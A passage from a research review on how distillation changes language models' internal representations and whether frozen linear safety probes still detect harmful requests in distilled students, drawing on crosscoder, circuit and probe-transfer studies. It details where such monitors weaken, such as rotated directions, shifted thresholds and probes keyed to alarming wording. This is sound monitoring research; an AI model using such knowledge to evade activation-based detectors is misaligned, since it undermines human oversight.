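The overlap is 1 when the two sets span the same subspace and would be about 0.006 for random subspaces of Qwen3-4B's 2,560-dimensional activations. Across three versions of the method, the final overlap with the starting model averaged between 0.67 and 0.72, equivalent to rotating each of the 16 directions 32° to 35° out of the original subspace. Most of the movement came early, and the safety domain kept more of its original subspace than the other domains did. However, these representations feed directly into the output layer, and the middle layers, which detectors usually read, may have moved by a different amount.

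*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy distillation changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning does. This doesn't establish that it affects detectors less, because the study measured weight updates, and changing a few weights can change activations a lot.

### Image classifiers with an undistilled control

Earlier work on images did compare students with networks of the same size trained without a teacher. Lee and Wallraven (2021), in *Visualizing the embedding space to explain the effect of knowledge distillation*, trained a small network with 0.37 million parameters to classify images into 100 classes, with and without distillation from a larger network. They then used Ivis, which trains another network to compress activations while keeping similar images together and dissimilar ones apart. They interpreted a lower final Ivis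 loss as a sign of a more compact representation.

At the last of five measurement points, networks with 2,500 labelled images had a loss of 0.180 with distillation and 0.240 without it. With 20,000 labelled images, the losses were 0.154 and 0.176. The first two points showed no consistent reduction. At the third, the distilled network had a lower loss than the control with 2,500 labels but a higher loss with 20,000 (0.299 against 0.260). The distilled networks had also trained on unlabelled images that the controls never saw, so the extra data could explain the compactness. The gap at the last point was smaller when the controls had more labelled images, which is consistent with this explanation.

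*A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018) used canonical correlations to measure how closely students resembled their teacher. Students trained with and without distillation scored about the same in shallow layers and differed mainly in deeper ones.

Theory does not predict that distillation causes permanent narrowing in every case. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) proves that, in generalised linear models and a simple matrix-approximation problem, students converge to the same solution whether they learn from a teacher or from the true targets. Distillation makes the training more efficient. Real students are far more complicated and train for a limited time, so differences could still appear.

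### Why the teacher is a poor baseline

Several studies that report narrowing compare the student only with its teacher. A small network can represent fewer features than a large one even without distillation, so this comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of size. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) estimates that Pythia-410M, a small open language model, represents about 28,700 features and that a student would need activations about 1,065 coordinates wide to hold them all. By the same formula, a student 512 coordinates wide could hold about half of them.

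Thayani (2026), in *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck*, distilled the image encoder CLIP into small convolutional networks with a loss based on cosine distance. On a ten-class image set, the teacher's effective rank was 88.7 and the students' was between 15.9 and 16.7, although the largest student had sixteen times as many parameters as the smallest. Thayani calls this a collapse and attributes it to the loss, because students with two other designs had even lower effective ranks (14.5 and 8.7). That is reasonable evidence that the student's design isn't the cause, but Thayani didn't train the same networks on the same images without a teacher, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from distillation.

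Intrinsic dimension can give the opposite ordering. *Progressive²* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in image models, teachers usually have a lower intrinsic dimension than students at the last hidden layer, where a low value tends to go with better predictions. A student that imitates such a teacher well should become narrower, so narrowing would be a sign of success. *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024) describes a method that instead closes the gap by first training the teacher to have a higher intrinsic dimension. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that distillation can broaden representations by freeing dimensions in models that combine several kinds of input.

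Low dimension can be a good sign at one layer and a bad sign at another. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (Cooper, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that dimension in image classifiers typically rises over roughly the first 70% of layers and falls over the rest. It also cites evidence that a higher peak goes with better performance. A good model can therefore have high dimension in its middle layers and low dimension at its last layer.

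In *Distillation Dynamics*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) measured every layer, but with a different statistic. They sorted the coordinates of each activation into 100 bins by value and computed the entropy of the histogram, which is low when most coordinates have similar values. In their teacher, a 24-layer vision transformer, entropy fell until about layer 9 and then rose. A 12-layer student trained only on the teacher's output probabilities developed a similar U-shape. The student lost most of the U-shape when an extra loss matched the frequency content of the first layer's features, or of both the first and last layers' features, while its accuracy stayed at about 77%. Matching more of the teacher's internal states made the student's entropy profile less like the teacher's. Distillation may not have caused the U-shape, since Tian and colleagues also found it in a vision transformer trained on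 ordinary labels.

### Narrower text and narrower activations

There is better evidence of narrowing in the text that students write. Cha and Cho treated SmolLM2-1.7B as the true source of text and trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on 10 million of its samples. They then trained 135-million-parameter students on text that the teacher generated at different sampling temperatures. As a control, they trained a student of the same size directly on the original samples.

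Precision here is the average log-probability that the 1.7B model assigns to the student's text, and recall is the average log-probability that the student assigns to the 1.7B model's text. For both measures, values closer to zero are better.

| Student's training text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |
| Teacher, temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher, temperature 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
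| Original samples, no teacher | −5.60 | −4.01 |

As the temperature fell and the teacher became more selective, the students' text became more probable and they covered the original distribution less well. Cha and Cho also plotted this narrowing as a cluster of embeddings, but a separate embedding model produced those from the students' finished text, so the plots contain no activations from the students.

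A student can write less varied text and still process a given prompt as before, so narrower output need not affect a detector that reads users' prompts. A detector that reads the student's own responses would receive less varied activations simply because the text is less varied. Researchers have to run the same texts through both models to find out whether the network itself has changed.

### Why these measures don't predict whether a probe works

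To test directly whether a broader representation is easier for a probe to read, Thayani added a second loss to the distillation and trained new linear probes to recognise the ten image classes.

| Training loss | Effective rank | New probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distillation only | 16.8 | 72.2% |
| Plus a loss that separates all images | 40.8 | 54.2% |
| Plus a loss that groups images by class | 8.0 | 71.7% |

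The student with the highest effective rank had the lowest probe accuracy. The loss that separates all images also pushes apart images of the same class, which weakened the differences between classes along the leading directions. But a low effective rank doesn't reliably mean that a student is easy to probe. In a second experiment with 100 classes, Thayani varied the temperature of the class-grouping loss, and effective rank rose from 16 to 32 while probe accuracy rose from 24% to 34%.

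Yılmaz and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment without distillation, which compared two ways of pre-training an encoder. The first left 28.1% of the variance in the top component and the second 11.9%, yet new linear probes averaged 78.6% and 79.2% accuracy, a difference too small to separate from noise. Retrieval by cosine similarity differed far more, ranking the right document first for 3.0% of queries with the first method and 10.9% with the second. Unlike cosine similarity, a newly trained probe can give little weight to a dominant direction that carries no useful information.

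A frozen probe also can't adjust its weights, and its failures are harder to detect. If every activation rotates together, mean cosine, effective rank, the top component's share, intrinsic dimension and parallelogram loss all stay the same, even though the old probe may now read an irrelevant direction. The overlap of the top 16 components would change under most such rotations, but not under one that leaves those components in place and rotates a safety direction outside them.

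What matters to a probe with weights $w$ is the separation $d'$, written to allow for uneven spread:

$$d' = \frac{w\cdot(\mu_{\text{unsafe}}-\mu_{\text{safe}})}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma\,w}}$$

Here the two $\mu$s are the student's mean activations on unsafe and safe prompts, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class, assumed equal for both. None of the measures above involves $w$, so two students with the same effective rank can give the same probe very different values of $d'$. Computing $d'$ requires labelled safe and unsafe prompts, and anyone who has those can run the old probe on the student and measure the probe's AUC directly.

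## Circuits and features compared before and after distillation

Measures of spread summarize all of a student's activations together, so they can't show whether a particular mechanism survived. Researchers have also identified the components that do a given job and the features in the activations. On simple tasks, the small students examined so far used much the same kinds of components as their teachers but relied more heavily on each one. Students compared with their own pre-distillation versions kept most of their features, and whether they gained new ones depended on the training.

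### One circuit in a teacher and its student

Each transformer layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The components a model needs for one task form a circuit. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares circuits in GPT-2, an open language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, with those in its student DistilGPT2, which has 6 layers and 82 million parameters.

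Their main task hides a counting sequence in filler text ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2"), and the model has to supply the next number. They measured performance by the logit difference,

$$\Delta\ell = \log\frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}},$$

where the wrong token is the last number already given. GPT-2 had a logit difference of 6.11, which makes the right number about 450 times as likely as the wrong one. DistilGPT2 had 3.75, or about 43 times.

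To find the circuit, Haskins and Adams disabled components by replacing their activations with averages from corrupted sequences. They kept a component in the circuit if disabling it cut the logit difference by at least 20%. Disabling everything outside the circuit reduced the logit difference by 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student. When they disabled the circuit itself, both models gave the wrong number a slightly higher logit than the correct one.

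Most of the important heads in GPT-2 had a counterpart in the student. The table shows how much of the logit difference each model lost without the head.

| What the head does | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spots repeated items | 28% | no counterpart |
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves the numbers to the final token | 42% | 73% |
| Finds the successor of the last number | 35% | 78% |

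The student also merged some components. GPT-2's MLPs in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) help compute the next number. A single MLP in the student resembles both, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 means that the main directions of variation coincide. The student has nothing similar to GPT-2's layer 8 MLP, which favours repeating the last number, and this omission looks helpful.

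Some parts became more specialised after distillation. The top five tokens for GPT-2's successor head included the right number in 87% of examples and the last number in 59%. For the student's head, these figures were 97% and 4%.

Distillation can also change which layer a detector should read. Haskins and Adams trained new linear probes at every layer to read the next number. In GPT-2, accuracy rose from 29% at layer 7 to 94% at layer 9, then fell. In DistilGPT2, it peaked at only 78%, at layer 4. A developer who wants to move a probe from teacher to student therefore has to find the right layer as well as a map between the two models' coordinates.

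### Reliance on fewer parts

Haskins and Adams repeated the test with two other pairs. DistilBERT is a six-layer student of BERT, a 12-layer text encoder. Minitron-4B is a student of Llama-3.1-8B. Its developers deleted half of Llama's 32 layers, then distilled the original model into what remained. The table gives the average loss on the number task from disabling one component, in percentage points of the logit difference, and an alignment score explained below.

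| Teacher and student | Average loss in teacher | Average loss in student | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron-4B | 0.84 | 2.20 | 0.978 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | 3.06 | 12.24 | 0.945 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.26 | 16.89 | 0.887 |

Part of the gap arises because each student has half as many layers, and so half as many components, as its teacher. That would double the average importance per component if the total stayed the same. The actual increase was fourfold for the GPT-2 pair, 2.7-fold for BERT and 2.6-fold for Llama. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of components whose removal lowered performance by more than 10% rose from 0.66% in Llama (7 of 1,056) to 1.89% in Minitron (10 of 528). The study also includes no models of the students' size trained without a teacher, so small size alone could explain the concentration.

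Components with similar activations didn't always play a similar role. The activations of the last MLPs in BERT and DistilBERT had a similarity of 0.93, yet disabling this component reduced BERT's logit difference by 77% and DistilBERT's by only 5%. A probe might detect the same information in both models even though only one of them depends heavily on it.

The alignment score summarises such comparisons over a whole model. Haskins and Adams first disable every component in turn and compute its influence, which is the resulting fall in logit difference divided by the largest such fall in that model. (An improvement counts as zero.) They then match each teacher component to the most similar student component of the same kind. For heads, the similarity is the cosine between average activations. For MLPs, it is the average absolute cosine between the three leading principal components. This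 gives $n$ pairs, one for each teacher component. If pair $i$ has similarity $s_i$, and its teacher and student components have influences $t_i$ and $u_i$, the score is the average

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\bigl(1-|t_i-u_i|\bigr).$$

A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.4 and 0.9, for example, contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The score does respond to damage: adding increasing random noise to DistilGPT2's activations lowered it until it levelled off at about 0.2. But it is too coarse to show whether any one mechanism survived. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so a complete mismatch on one of them lowers the average by at most 1/156, or about 0.006.

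The results show the same problem. On a version of the task with number words instead of digits, GPT-2 clearly preferred the right answer (a logit difference of 3.81) and DistilGPT2 preferred the wrong one (−1.64), yet their alignment score was 0.940. DistilGPT2 also failed a task that required identifying who received something in a sentence with two names, and the score there was 0.918. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, still scored 0.765. The scores also depend on the set-up. A run with 100 examples instead of 384 gave the GPT-2 pair 0.865 on the number task, although the ranking of the three pairs did not change.

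### When a student learns a different cue

A student can match its teacher's outputs while computing them differently, if the training data allow it. Wu, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* by changing the inputs and observing the outputs, without looking inside the networks. By their definition, a model uses a mechanism, such as an object's shape, if its output stays the same whenever everything about the image except the shape changes.

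In their clearest case, the teacher learned a hard rule about strings of bits, and the distillation data also contained an easy cue. When the cue agreed with the rule in every example, the student never learned the rule, even though the teacher relied only on it. When some examples lacked the cue, the student learned the rule, but took longer when more examples contained the cue.

Wu and colleagues found related effects in images that combined a photograph, a picture of clothing and a patch of random pixels whose position indicated the correct label. Students readily learned to use the patch's position and learned less about the photograph as a result. They could also learn a cue their teacher had never seen. A teacher that recognised only the patch labelled the images correctly, and a student could learn from those labels to use the clothing instead.

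One remedy is to match derivatives as well as outputs. The Jacobian $J(x)$ of a model lists how each output changes with each coordinate of the input, and Jacobian matching adds this penalty to the usual distillation loss:

$$\|J_s(x)-J_t(x)\|^2$$

Suppose every training input has two equal coordinates, $x_1 = x_2$. The teacher outputs $x_1$ and the student outputs $x_2$. Their outputs agree on all the data, so the ordinary distillation loss is zero. But their Jacobians are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which gives a Jacobian-matching penalty of 2.

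The penalty works because it compares the models in the neighbourhood of each example. If both respond almost linearly to a small random disturbance $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_s(x+\varepsilon)-f_t(x+\varepsilon)\|^2 \approx \|f_s(x)-f_t(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\|J_s(x)-J_t(x)\|^2.$$

Matching Jacobians is therefore much like distilling on slightly disturbed copies of each input, in which cues that normally occur together come apart.

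In the bit-string puzzle, Jacobian matching helped students learn the hard rule in fewer steps. With images, it made students less likely to learn cues that their teacher had not learned. Wu and colleagues call the image effect subtle and warn against generalising from their datasets. Their students were the same size as their teachers, so the experiments isolate the effect of the data and provide little evidence about compression. A third method, which trains the student's last hidden layer to share information with the teacher's, brought the student's outputs closest to the teacher's but lowered accuracy by around 40%.

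The same thing could happen with safety data. If every harmful request in the distillation text contained certain alarming words, a student could copy its teacher's refusals by spotting those words, and its activations would contain less information about harmful intent for a detector to use.

### How a crosscoder finds shared features

A student and its starting model have the same layers and similar coordinates, so they can be compared in finer detail. The usual tool is a crosscoder, a small network that learns one list of features for both models. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one recognisable property of the input, such as a place name or the word "wait".

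A researcher runs the same text through both models and records their activations at a middle layer, $a_A$ for the starting model and $a_B$ for the student. For each token, the crosscoder computes how strongly every feature fires:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be completely off. The crosscoder then rebuilds both activations from the same strengths $f_k$, but with a separate decoder vector for each model:

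$$\hat a_A = \sum_k f_k\, d_k^A + c_A, \qquad \hat a_B = \sum_k f_k\, d_k^B + c_B$$

Training adjusts all the matrices, vectors and constants to minimise the reconstruction errors plus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, that keeps most features off:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a_A-\hat a_A\|^2 + \|a_B-\hat a_B\|^2 + \beta\sum_k f_k\left(\|d_k^A\|+\|d_k^B\|\right)$$

If a feature matters only to the student, a long $d_k^A$ would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks it. The lengths of the decoder vectors therefore indicate which model uses the feature:

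$$r_k = \frac{\|d_k^B\|_1}{\|d_k^A\|_1+\|d_k^B\|_1}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. A ratio of 0.5 means the feature is shared, a ratio near 1 means it is specific to the student, and a ratio near 0 means only the starting model uses it. If the student's vector is four times as long as the starting model's, the ratio is 0.8.

This method has two weaknesses. The penalty can shrink a feature's decoder vector for one model to zero when the feature contributes only a little to that model's activations, which makes a shared feature look specific to the other model. The ratio also compares only lengths, so two vectors of equal length give 0.5 even if they point in different directions. A frozen probe works only if the direction stays the same, so it may not detect a feature that the ratio classes as shared.

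### Reasoning features in DeepSeek's students

Baek and Tegmark trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on DeepSeek's Qwen students with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, each paired with its base model. The training text was 400 million tokens, half from R1's reasoning and half from general sources. Most features had a ratio close to 0.5, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards both ends of the range. The average ratio was highest in the 14-billion-parameter pair, which may mean that larger students develop more features of their own.

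Some of the features most specific to the students fire when the model doubts its own reasoning or checks a calculation. To test whether they affect behaviour, Baek and Tegmark switched off features that fire on tokens such as "Wait" and "Therefore" and have a ratio above 0.5. The student's logit for the token fell sharply, but the base model's hardly changed. This is good evidence that the student uses these features, but weaker evidence that the base model doesn't, because a ratio above 0.5 selects features with shorter decoder vectors in the base model, and removing a shorter vector changes less.

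The researchers also added a single feature's decoder vector to the student's activations as it wrote. With one feature, the student reasoned at great length about "What is 5-1?" and kept rechecking the answer. With another feature, it solved a number sequence more quickly than usual. These are individual examples, and the study gives no success rate.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. They ranked all 32,768 features by their effect on the probability of writing "wait" and examined the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most. Both groups contained many features shared by the two models, so the student's new tendency to stop and reconsider relies partly on features the base model already had. The group that lowered the probability contained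 more student-specific features than the group that raised it.

Troitskii and colleagues then steered the student with four of these features, one at a time, for the first 100 tokens of its answers to 100 maths problems. The answers became 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed within three points of the original 81% with three of the features but fell to 61% with the fourth. The researchers caution that crosscoders separate shared features from model-specific ones imperfectly.

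### Changed use of existing features in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation changed features much less. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 17,000 maths problems, in separate runs with three teachers. Their crosscoders keep only the strongest features on each batch of text, about 50 per token on average, instead of penalising decoder length. This avoids the penalty's tendency to make shared features look specific to one model.

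An ordinary crosscoder can't show how training changes the use of a shared feature, because it computes a single strength for that feature across all the models. Yu and colleagues trained each crosscoder on the teacher and on the student before and after distillation. To measure how strongly a feature fires in one version of the student, they put that version's activation into both student inputs and left the teacher's activation in place. Switching to the other version changed only the student's activation, so any difference in firing came from the student.

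They compared the versions on three million tokens that the crosscoders had not trained on. No feature fired at least ten times in one version and never in the other. Most of the frequently used features fired about as often after distillation as before. The last column of the table shows how much of the teacher's lead on competition maths the student closed.

| Teacher | Frequent features whose firing rate changed by less than 20% | Features dominated by the teacher | Share of the teacher's lead gained |
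|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 98.2% | 0 | 80% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 99.6% | 42 | 26% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99.4% | 30 | 9% |

The teacher dominates a feature when it accounts for more than half of the feature's total decoder length across the three models. An equal split would give each model a third. The student's average share of the features the teacher dominates was 0.19 both before and after training, and its share of any single one changed by at most 0.015. Yu and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation doesn't pass on the teacher's own features.

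Yu and colleagues' table of accuracies weakens that conclusion. The student learned a lot only from the JustRL teacher, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning, which had no features of its own. It learned much less from the two teachers that did. Many of the teacher-dominated features that Yu and colleagues display fire on things like film titles, religious texts, place names and the dates of web posts. Such features would be of little use to a student training on maths problems. The crosscoders also explain only about 82% of the variance in the student's activations, so they could have missed changes in other features.

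Although firing rates were stable, the set of features active on a given token also changed somewhat. On an average token, 8% to 12% of the features active before or after training were active in only one of the two versions. About 50 features are active at a time, so two or three stopped firing and two or three others started. With the JustRL teacher, the largest changes included features for words that steer a line of reasoning. A feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often after distillation, which is close to its rate in the teacher, where it fired 34% less often than in the original student. A feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often after distillation.

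Developers often fine-tune a student on some of the teacher's solutions before on-policy distillation. Yu and colleagues tested this step by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 704 correct solutions from its four-billion-parameter teacher. The fine-tuning added no features either, but it changed how existing ones fired. When the researchers added the same changes to the activations of a student distilled without fine-tuning, its accuracy rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of a student that had been fine-tuned first. Assigning the changes to the wrong features didn't help.

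The 704 solutions used for fine-tuning were all about mathematics, but the fine-tuning had a large side effect on a feature that fires on a garbled character found in web text. This feature fired 16,493 times on the test tokens before the fine-tuning and only 1,092 times after it. Every feature still counted as shared under the length ratio, but a detector that relied on this one would have almost stopped firing.

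### Why a stronger model's solutions may add features

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two copies of the same base model on the same 47,000 maths problems. One copy learned by ordinary text distillation, from complete solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for correct final answers.

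The distilled copy had many features with a ratio above 0.8 and some close to 1. It had also largely lost some of the base model's features. The copy trained by reinforcement learning had few features at either extreme. Shi and colleagues found the same contrast in Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The distilled copies acquired their most distinctive features early and mostly kept them, whereas the top features of the copies trained by reinforcement learning kept changing until late in training.

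The distilled copies also lost some abilities unrelated to mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, distillation raised the score on a set of maths problems from 40% to 69% but lowered accuracy on common-sense questions from 78% to 30%. Reinforcement learning improved maths by a similar amount and left common-sense accuracy at 76%.

Shi and colleagues used the length penalty that can make shared features look specific to one model. Their reinforcement-learning copies showed few specific features with the same kind of crosscoder, so the penalty alone probably doesn't explain the contrast with distillation. But it could inflate the count of specific features more when the models differ more. The learning rate may also have contributed, since it was 50 times higher for distillation than for reinforcement learning.

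Several differences could explain why the 704 solutions in the on-policy study added nothing. Shi and colleagues used far more solutions, from a much larger model, and updated all the weights. Yu and colleagues updated only small add-on matrices and took the solutions from the same teacher that later scored the student. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. DeepSeek's students are closer to the case in which features appeared, because they trained on 800,000 samples curated with a far larger model. Baek and Tegmark found features specific to those students.

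### What this means for detectors

None of these six studies isolates a feature for harmfulness, refusal or deception, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety detectors. The crosscoders were trained on reasoning and general text that was not selected for harmful requests, so they might not have learned a safety feature that rarely fires on such text.

A detector can't read a feature that the student lacks, even with a map from the teacher's coordinates to the student's, because the map can only rearrange information in the student's activations. At best, the detector would pick up other features that tend to fire on the same inputs. But many teacher-dominated features are weak in the student rather than absent. In the on-policy study, the student's decoder vectors for these features were on average about a third as long as the teacher's, after correcting for width. A probe could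 still find such a feature, but its signal-to-noise ratio would be lower.

A shared feature is a better basis for a detector, but it can fire on different inputs after distillation. In the on-policy runs, the student's feature directions were nearly the same before and after training, yet some features fired a third less often or a third more often. Comparing directions alone would miss this. If a detector flags a prompt when one feature fires, a drop of that size could make it miss many more prompts. A probe that combines many features is less affected, unless their firing rates all rise or all fall.

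New features can disturb an old probe too. Suppose that the student has acquired a feature with decoder vector $d_k$. Whenever it fires with strength $f_k$, it adds

$$f_k\,(w\cdot d_k)$$

to the score of a frozen probe with weights $w$. The starting model's activations never contained this feature, so nothing in the fitting of the probe made $w$ perpendicular to $d_k$. In thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and one new feature will usually matter little. Many that fire together can add up. If they fire equally on safe and unsafe text, they shift all the scores and upset the threshold, and if they fire more on one kind, they also change the ranking. The new features in DeepSeek's students fire on words such as "wait", which are common in the students' reasoning and rare in users' requests, so a detector that reads the reasoning is at greater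 risk than one that reads only the prompt.

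## Testing unchanged probes on distilled models

To test directly whether detectors survive distillation, Tsatsos ran harmful-request probes unchanged on four of DeepSeek's distilled students. The probes ranked prompts about as well as before, although the safety direction had rotated by more than 30° in every student. It is less clear how much the probes were detecting harm in the first place, because on one of the two test sets, some did only slightly better than a classifier that used only the prompt's text.

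### How the test worked

Tsatsos trained a linear probe on each of four starting models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B), then applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from the same starting model. One was the DeepSeek student. The other was the original developer's instruction-tuned chat model, which shows how more ordinary training affects the same probe.

The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts reuse the alarming words of the safe ones, so the question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each with some kinds of safe prompt and their unsafe counterparts, then trained a probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. Tsatsos repeated this with each group as the test set, so a probe was never tested on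 the kinds of prompt it had trained on.

Tsatsos also chose the layer using only the seven training groups. At each layer, Tsatsos computed the safety direction on six groups and tested it on the seventh, repeating this until each group had been the test group once, then kept the layer with the best average. The chosen layer could differ between rounds, and for Qwen2.5-14B it ranged from 27 to 45.

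A second test used 2,474 prompts from other sources. OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal, supplied 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation step classified as benign, and 655 that it classified as toxic. The other 500 were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For this test, each probe was trained on all 450 XSTest prompts and read one fixed layer per model.

### Ranking before and after distillation

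The table gives the AUCs and the angle by which the safety direction turned. The OR-Bench columns show how well a probe separates toxic prompts from alarming but benign ones.

| Starting model | Angle | XSTest: starting model | XSTest: old probe on student | XSTest: new probe on student | OR-Bench: starting model | OR-Bench: change on student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.747 | −0.010 |
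| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.669 | +0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.702 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.840 | −0.015 |

On XSTest, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010. All four 95% intervals include zero, but this doesn't show that the probes work equally well on the students. The intervals include losses as large as 0.045 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.034 for Llama. They are also too narrow, because Tsatsos computed them as if the eight rounds were independent, when any two rounds share six of their seven training groups. On OR-Bench, two of the changes are clearly different from zero, a gain for Llama and a small loss for Qwen2.5-32B.

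Comparing the old probe's AUC before and after distillation slightly understates how much AUC is lost by not retraining it. New probes separated the classes slightly better in every student than the original probes had in the starting models, and this improved separability offset some of the old probes' losses. The old probe scored 0.006 to 0.033 AUC lower than a new probe on the same student on XSTest, and 0.002 to 0.022 lower on OR-Bench. For most purposes, that difference is too small to justify collecting activations and retraining.

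Losses were also larger on some kinds of prompts than the averages suggest. When Tsatsos fixed one layer for all eight rounds, Llama's AUC on XSTest fell by an average of 0.019. The drop came from two groups of prompts, those about historical events, where AUC fell by 0.125, and those about privacy, where it fell by 0.062. Each group has only 50 to 75 prompts, so these figures are noisy, but an auditor who cares about one kind of request should test that kind separately.

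### Why a 30° turn cost so little

Distillation rotated the safety direction by 30.5° to 35.1°. To test whether this rotation was specific to safety, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from the same prompts, using labels unrelated to safety. Dividing eight groups of prompts into two sets of four gave 35 of these directions, one for each possible split, and each ran from the average of one set to the average of the other. The other three used labels that marked prompts beginning with "How", prompts of above-median length, and prompts with a capitalised word after the first word.

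These directions turned by similar amounts. In three families, the safety direction turned more than all 35 group-based controls, and in the Qwen2.5-Math-7B family it turned less than all of them, but the margins were only about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction turned further than the safety direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to have moved the representation as a whole, with no particular effect on safety. That is reassuring about accidental damage, but it is weak evidence about distillation on text chosen to change how a model treats harmful requests.

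The angle was also a poor predictor of how well the probe worked. Instruction tuning turned Qwen2.5-14B's safety direction by 17°, and the old probe's AUC rose by 0.027. Distillation turned it by 31°, and the AUC still rose by 0.003.

The old probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation that new probes achieved on the students, in the order of the table. These figures are higher than the 82% to 86% that the cosine rule for round Gaussian clouds predicts from the angles. One likely reason is that part of the rotation was into directions where activations hardly vary, which adds almost no noise to a probe's scores.

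However, the evidence for this explanation is thin. The excess over $\cos\theta$ was 16 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with an interval of ±13, and 6 to 8 points for the other three, with intervals that include zero. For the instruction-tuned models, the differences ranged from −7 to +8 points. Tsatsos presents the pattern as exploratory. There is stronger support for the practical advice to measure a probe's AUC on the new model instead of inferring it from an angle.

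### Harm or alarming words

A probe that only detected alarming words would probably pass this transfer test too, since a distilled model still has to represent the words of its prompt. The value of a probe that passes therefore depends on what it detected before distillation.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, give reasons for pessimism. They trained classifiers on the final-layer activations of chat models to tell harmful questions from ordinary instructions. One classifier, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was 99.5% accurate on held-out prompts from its training sources but caught only 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 42% in AdvBench. Classifiers that used only counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well on the training sources, with accuracy mostly above 95%.

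Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A classifier trained on AdvBench and Alpaca recognised only 21% of these harmless versions as benign. It recognised 96% after a language model rephrased the same harmless content. On the safe half of XSTest, false-positive rates were 40% to 80%.

The poor results on new datasets partly reflect the threshold. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of prompts that score above a fixed threshold. If all scores shift down, that share can collapse even when the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. The rephrasing result is harder to dismiss, because the probe's verdict on the same harmless content changed with the wording.

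Tsatsos used this work as the basis for a control. A logistic regression trained on sequences of three to five characters, with no access to any model, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. Using single words gave 0.679, and using prompt length alone gave 0.508, which is close to chance. The probes on the starting models beat the character classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, with a lead in all eight groups for all four models. The character classifier's score doesn't depend on which model processes the prompt, so the unchanged probes' lead on the students can be calculated from the table, and it is 0.15 to 0.21. On XSTest, then, the probes detect information beyond the prompt's surface text, and that information is still present after distillation.

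The result on OR-Bench is weaker. The next table shows the probes' lead over the text classifier on both sets, and the share of each kind of prompt that the starting models' probes flagged at their default threshold.

| Starting model | Lead on XSTest | Lead on OR-Bench | Toxic flagged | Alarming but benign flagged | Ordinary flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
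| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.03 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 | 0.06 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
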